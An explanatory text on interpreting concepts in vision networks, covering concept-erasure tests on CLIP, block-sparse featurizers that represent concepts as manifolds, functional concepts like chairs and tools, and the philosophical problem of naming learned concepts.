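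The networks still assigned 96% of the edited images to their original classes, even though erasing the same concepts directly from the activations had changed the answers. The activations for the edited images also still had positive scores for the erased concepts. The researchers conclude that vision encoders may infer concepts from context when the matching pixels are gone.

Another explanation is that the vector for "sea" partly represents ships. Canizales and colleagues made the vectors from captions, and CLIP learned from captioned photographs, in which ships are usually at sea. A picture of a ship on grass could then score above zero for "sea" without the network inferring any water. To tell the explanations apart, one could compare the ship on grass with other objects on grass that rarely occur near water but have an equally weak link to the word "sea" in CLIP's text vectors. In either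 case, a positive score for "sea" is not evidence of water in the picture.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses object removal as a control. The researchers erased one object from each photograph and filled the gap with plausible background. If a model still detects the erased object, it must be relying on context, so that photograph is unsuitable for studying how the model finds objects.

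The same control would improve tests of colour and shape. Suppose a concept for red feet scores 4.0 on a photograph, 2.8 after someone recolours the feet and 2.5 after someone removes them. Recolouring lowers the whole score by 30%. But only 1.5 of the 4.0 depends on the feet, and recolouring accounts for 1.2 of that, or 80%. The remaining 2.5 comes from the rest of the picture, perhaps from a duck's bill or a pond, and might also be a response to colour or shape there.

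### Concepts with several dimensions

So far, each concept has had one score, but a concept can also vary while remaining equally present, as a curve does when it rotates. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) looked for such concepts with *block-sparse featurizers*. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they switch groups of directions on or off instead of single directions. Each group, or *block*, can represent a *manifold*, a curved line or surface within the activation space, which has many more dimensions.

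Let $z$ be the vector of a block's activations on an image patch. Its length $\lVert z\rVert$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows which version of the concept it is.

Suppose a block for feet has two activations, which change from (3, 4) to (4, 3) when someone recolours the foot. The length, which represents the foot's presence, stays at 5, so a test of presence alone would find no effect of hue. But a sparse autoencoder might have a feature for the first activation alone. That feature would rise from 3 to 4, so a test on it would find an effect. Both results are correct, because the colour determines the kind of foot but not whether there is one.

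Fel and colleagues trained featurizers on DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. On average, a block used about three dimensions, even when it could use up to 16. Blocks with two to four dimensions also described the activations more compactly than single directions did. On artificial data with known answers, blocks recovered 93–97% of the variation in each concept's contribution, compared with 53% for a sparse autoencoder. That test favours blocks, because the researchers generated the data by adding up manifolds, the structure the featurizers are designed to find. They describe the assumption that activations have this structure as a model, not an established fact.

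One block covered the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the family of units that had come closest to responding to shape alone. Each neuron responds to curves in a narrow range of orientations, while the block stays active as the curve turns through a full circle. The block as a whole therefore represents the presence of a curve, which is a shape concept, and activity within the block varies with the direction the curve faces.

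Other blocks don't fit under one aspect. One contains both cabbages and cauliflowers. Images generated for points along a path through this block change smoothly from leafy heads to florets, so surface and form change together, and probably colour too. Dividing this change into texture and shape would be arbitrary. In the image generator SDXL, Fel and colleagues laid a grid over the blocks for concepts such as hats and coffee and generated a picture for each point. Neighbouring pictures were alike, but the axes had no clear meaning. The dimensions within a concept therefore need not match colour, texture, shape or any other named property.

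Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around them. The strength of another block followed the amount of sunlight on the objects at every height of the sun, and a separate block tracked the volume of cast shadow. Both blocks were active for all twelve objects, so they don't depend on a particular outline.

Light affects colour, texture and shape, but it is not one of the listed aspects. A low sun darkens colours, brings out the grain of a surface and adds the edge of a shadow. Altering one aspect at a time might show that the shadow block responds to contrast and shape, but not that the sun's position is the common cause.

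### Chairs and tools

Some concepts are defined by what a thing is for. A chair is something made for one person to sit on. Most chairs have a seat at knee height, legs and a back, and a network can learn these regularities. But a beanbag has no legs, a bar stool may have no back, and a doll's chair that nobody could sit on has a seat, legs and a back. Even a complete list of the visual features that usually go with chairs would leave out their purpose.

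A network that classifies single photographs can't respond directly to a chair's purpose, because its output depends only on pixels. It can respond to further visual evidence of that purpose, such as a table in front of the chair or a person sitting on it. This evidence consists of relations between objects, not the colour, texture or shape of the chair. Shares for the three aspects would leave it out or, worse, count it as shape, because shuffling the tiles of a photograph separates the chair from the table as well as breaking up the chair's shape.

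"Tool" is harder still, since a hammer, a sponge and a tape measure have almost nothing visible in common. A concept that covers them probably works like a long OR over different kinds of object. Suppose it relies only on shape for hammers and only on texture for sponges, and half of the photographs show hammers and half show sponges. Removing the shape causes a loss of 10 for every hammer and none for any sponge, and removing the texture does the opposite. The average loss is 5 for each aspect, so the concept appears to use both equally, although it doesn't do so in any single photograph. Reporting the results separately for each kind of object would avoid this mistake.

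### Who decides what a concept is called

*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) distinguishes a concept's *extension*, the things it applies to, from its meaning. The meaning includes relations to other concepts, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Räz accepts that networks learn some of these relations, but argues that the methods for finding concepts all rely on a limited set of examples, or on generated images that a person still has to interpret. A set of examples covers only part of a concept's extension, and many different meanings are consistent with that part.

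Letting people describe the active regions, instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, doesn't solve this problem. Where a person sees a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz connects this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that observing how people use a word doesn't determine what it refers to. Saying that a network has learned the concept "airplane" is therefore always partly a human interpretation.

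Tests of colour, texture and shape can narrow down the interpretations. Pictures of a matt plane and a shiny pipe would help distinguish "plane" from "shiny tube". But a test can only separate two descriptions if some picture fits one but not the other. "Plane" and "shape typical of planes" may fit exactly the same possible photographs, and then the choice between them depends on what people want to use the name for.

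The explanations also depend on which words are available. Canizales and colleagues found that "rack", which can mean a deer's antlers or a set of shelves, explained the classification of deer when combined with the absence of "industrial". They interpret this as the model separating the two meanings. However, the ambiguity comes from the researchers' English vocabulary rather than from the network, and if that vocabulary had included "antlers", the explanation might not have needed the second condition.

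Even colour words can be a poor fit for learned concepts. Räz describes research comparing languages, in which the boundaries of all the colour terms shift with the number of terms. He uses this as an analogy for networks, where the space for concepts is also limited and each concept may depend on the others. A network that has to tell scarlet birds from crimson ones could divide the reds differently from one that only has to find fire engines, and "red" would then be only an approximate name in both.

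Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses. If a vector fitted to example images and a picture generated to activate the same units both indicate stripes, the agreement is better evidence than either result alone, but it isn't proof, because the methods could still share a weakness. Räz also recommends artificial datasets with labels for parts and textures as well as objects, so that researchers have more control over what a concept means.

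Aspect scores can be useful in this kind of combination because they don't depend on the concept's name. If a hue shift lowers the foot prototype's similarity by 1.2, it does so whether people call the prototype "red foot", "duck" or nothing. The scores can also show that a name like "webbed foot" is misleading, if removing the webbing hardly lowers the similarity and removing both the webbing and the red still lowers it only a little. The second test is needed because the prototype might be an OR concept, for which redness alone is enough.

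Colour, texture and shape give seven such losses: three for single aspects, three for pairs and one for all three. If the loss for every combination is close to the sum of its members' losses, shares are a fair summary. If not, reporting the combinations is more accurate, for example by stating that the concept needs red and round together.
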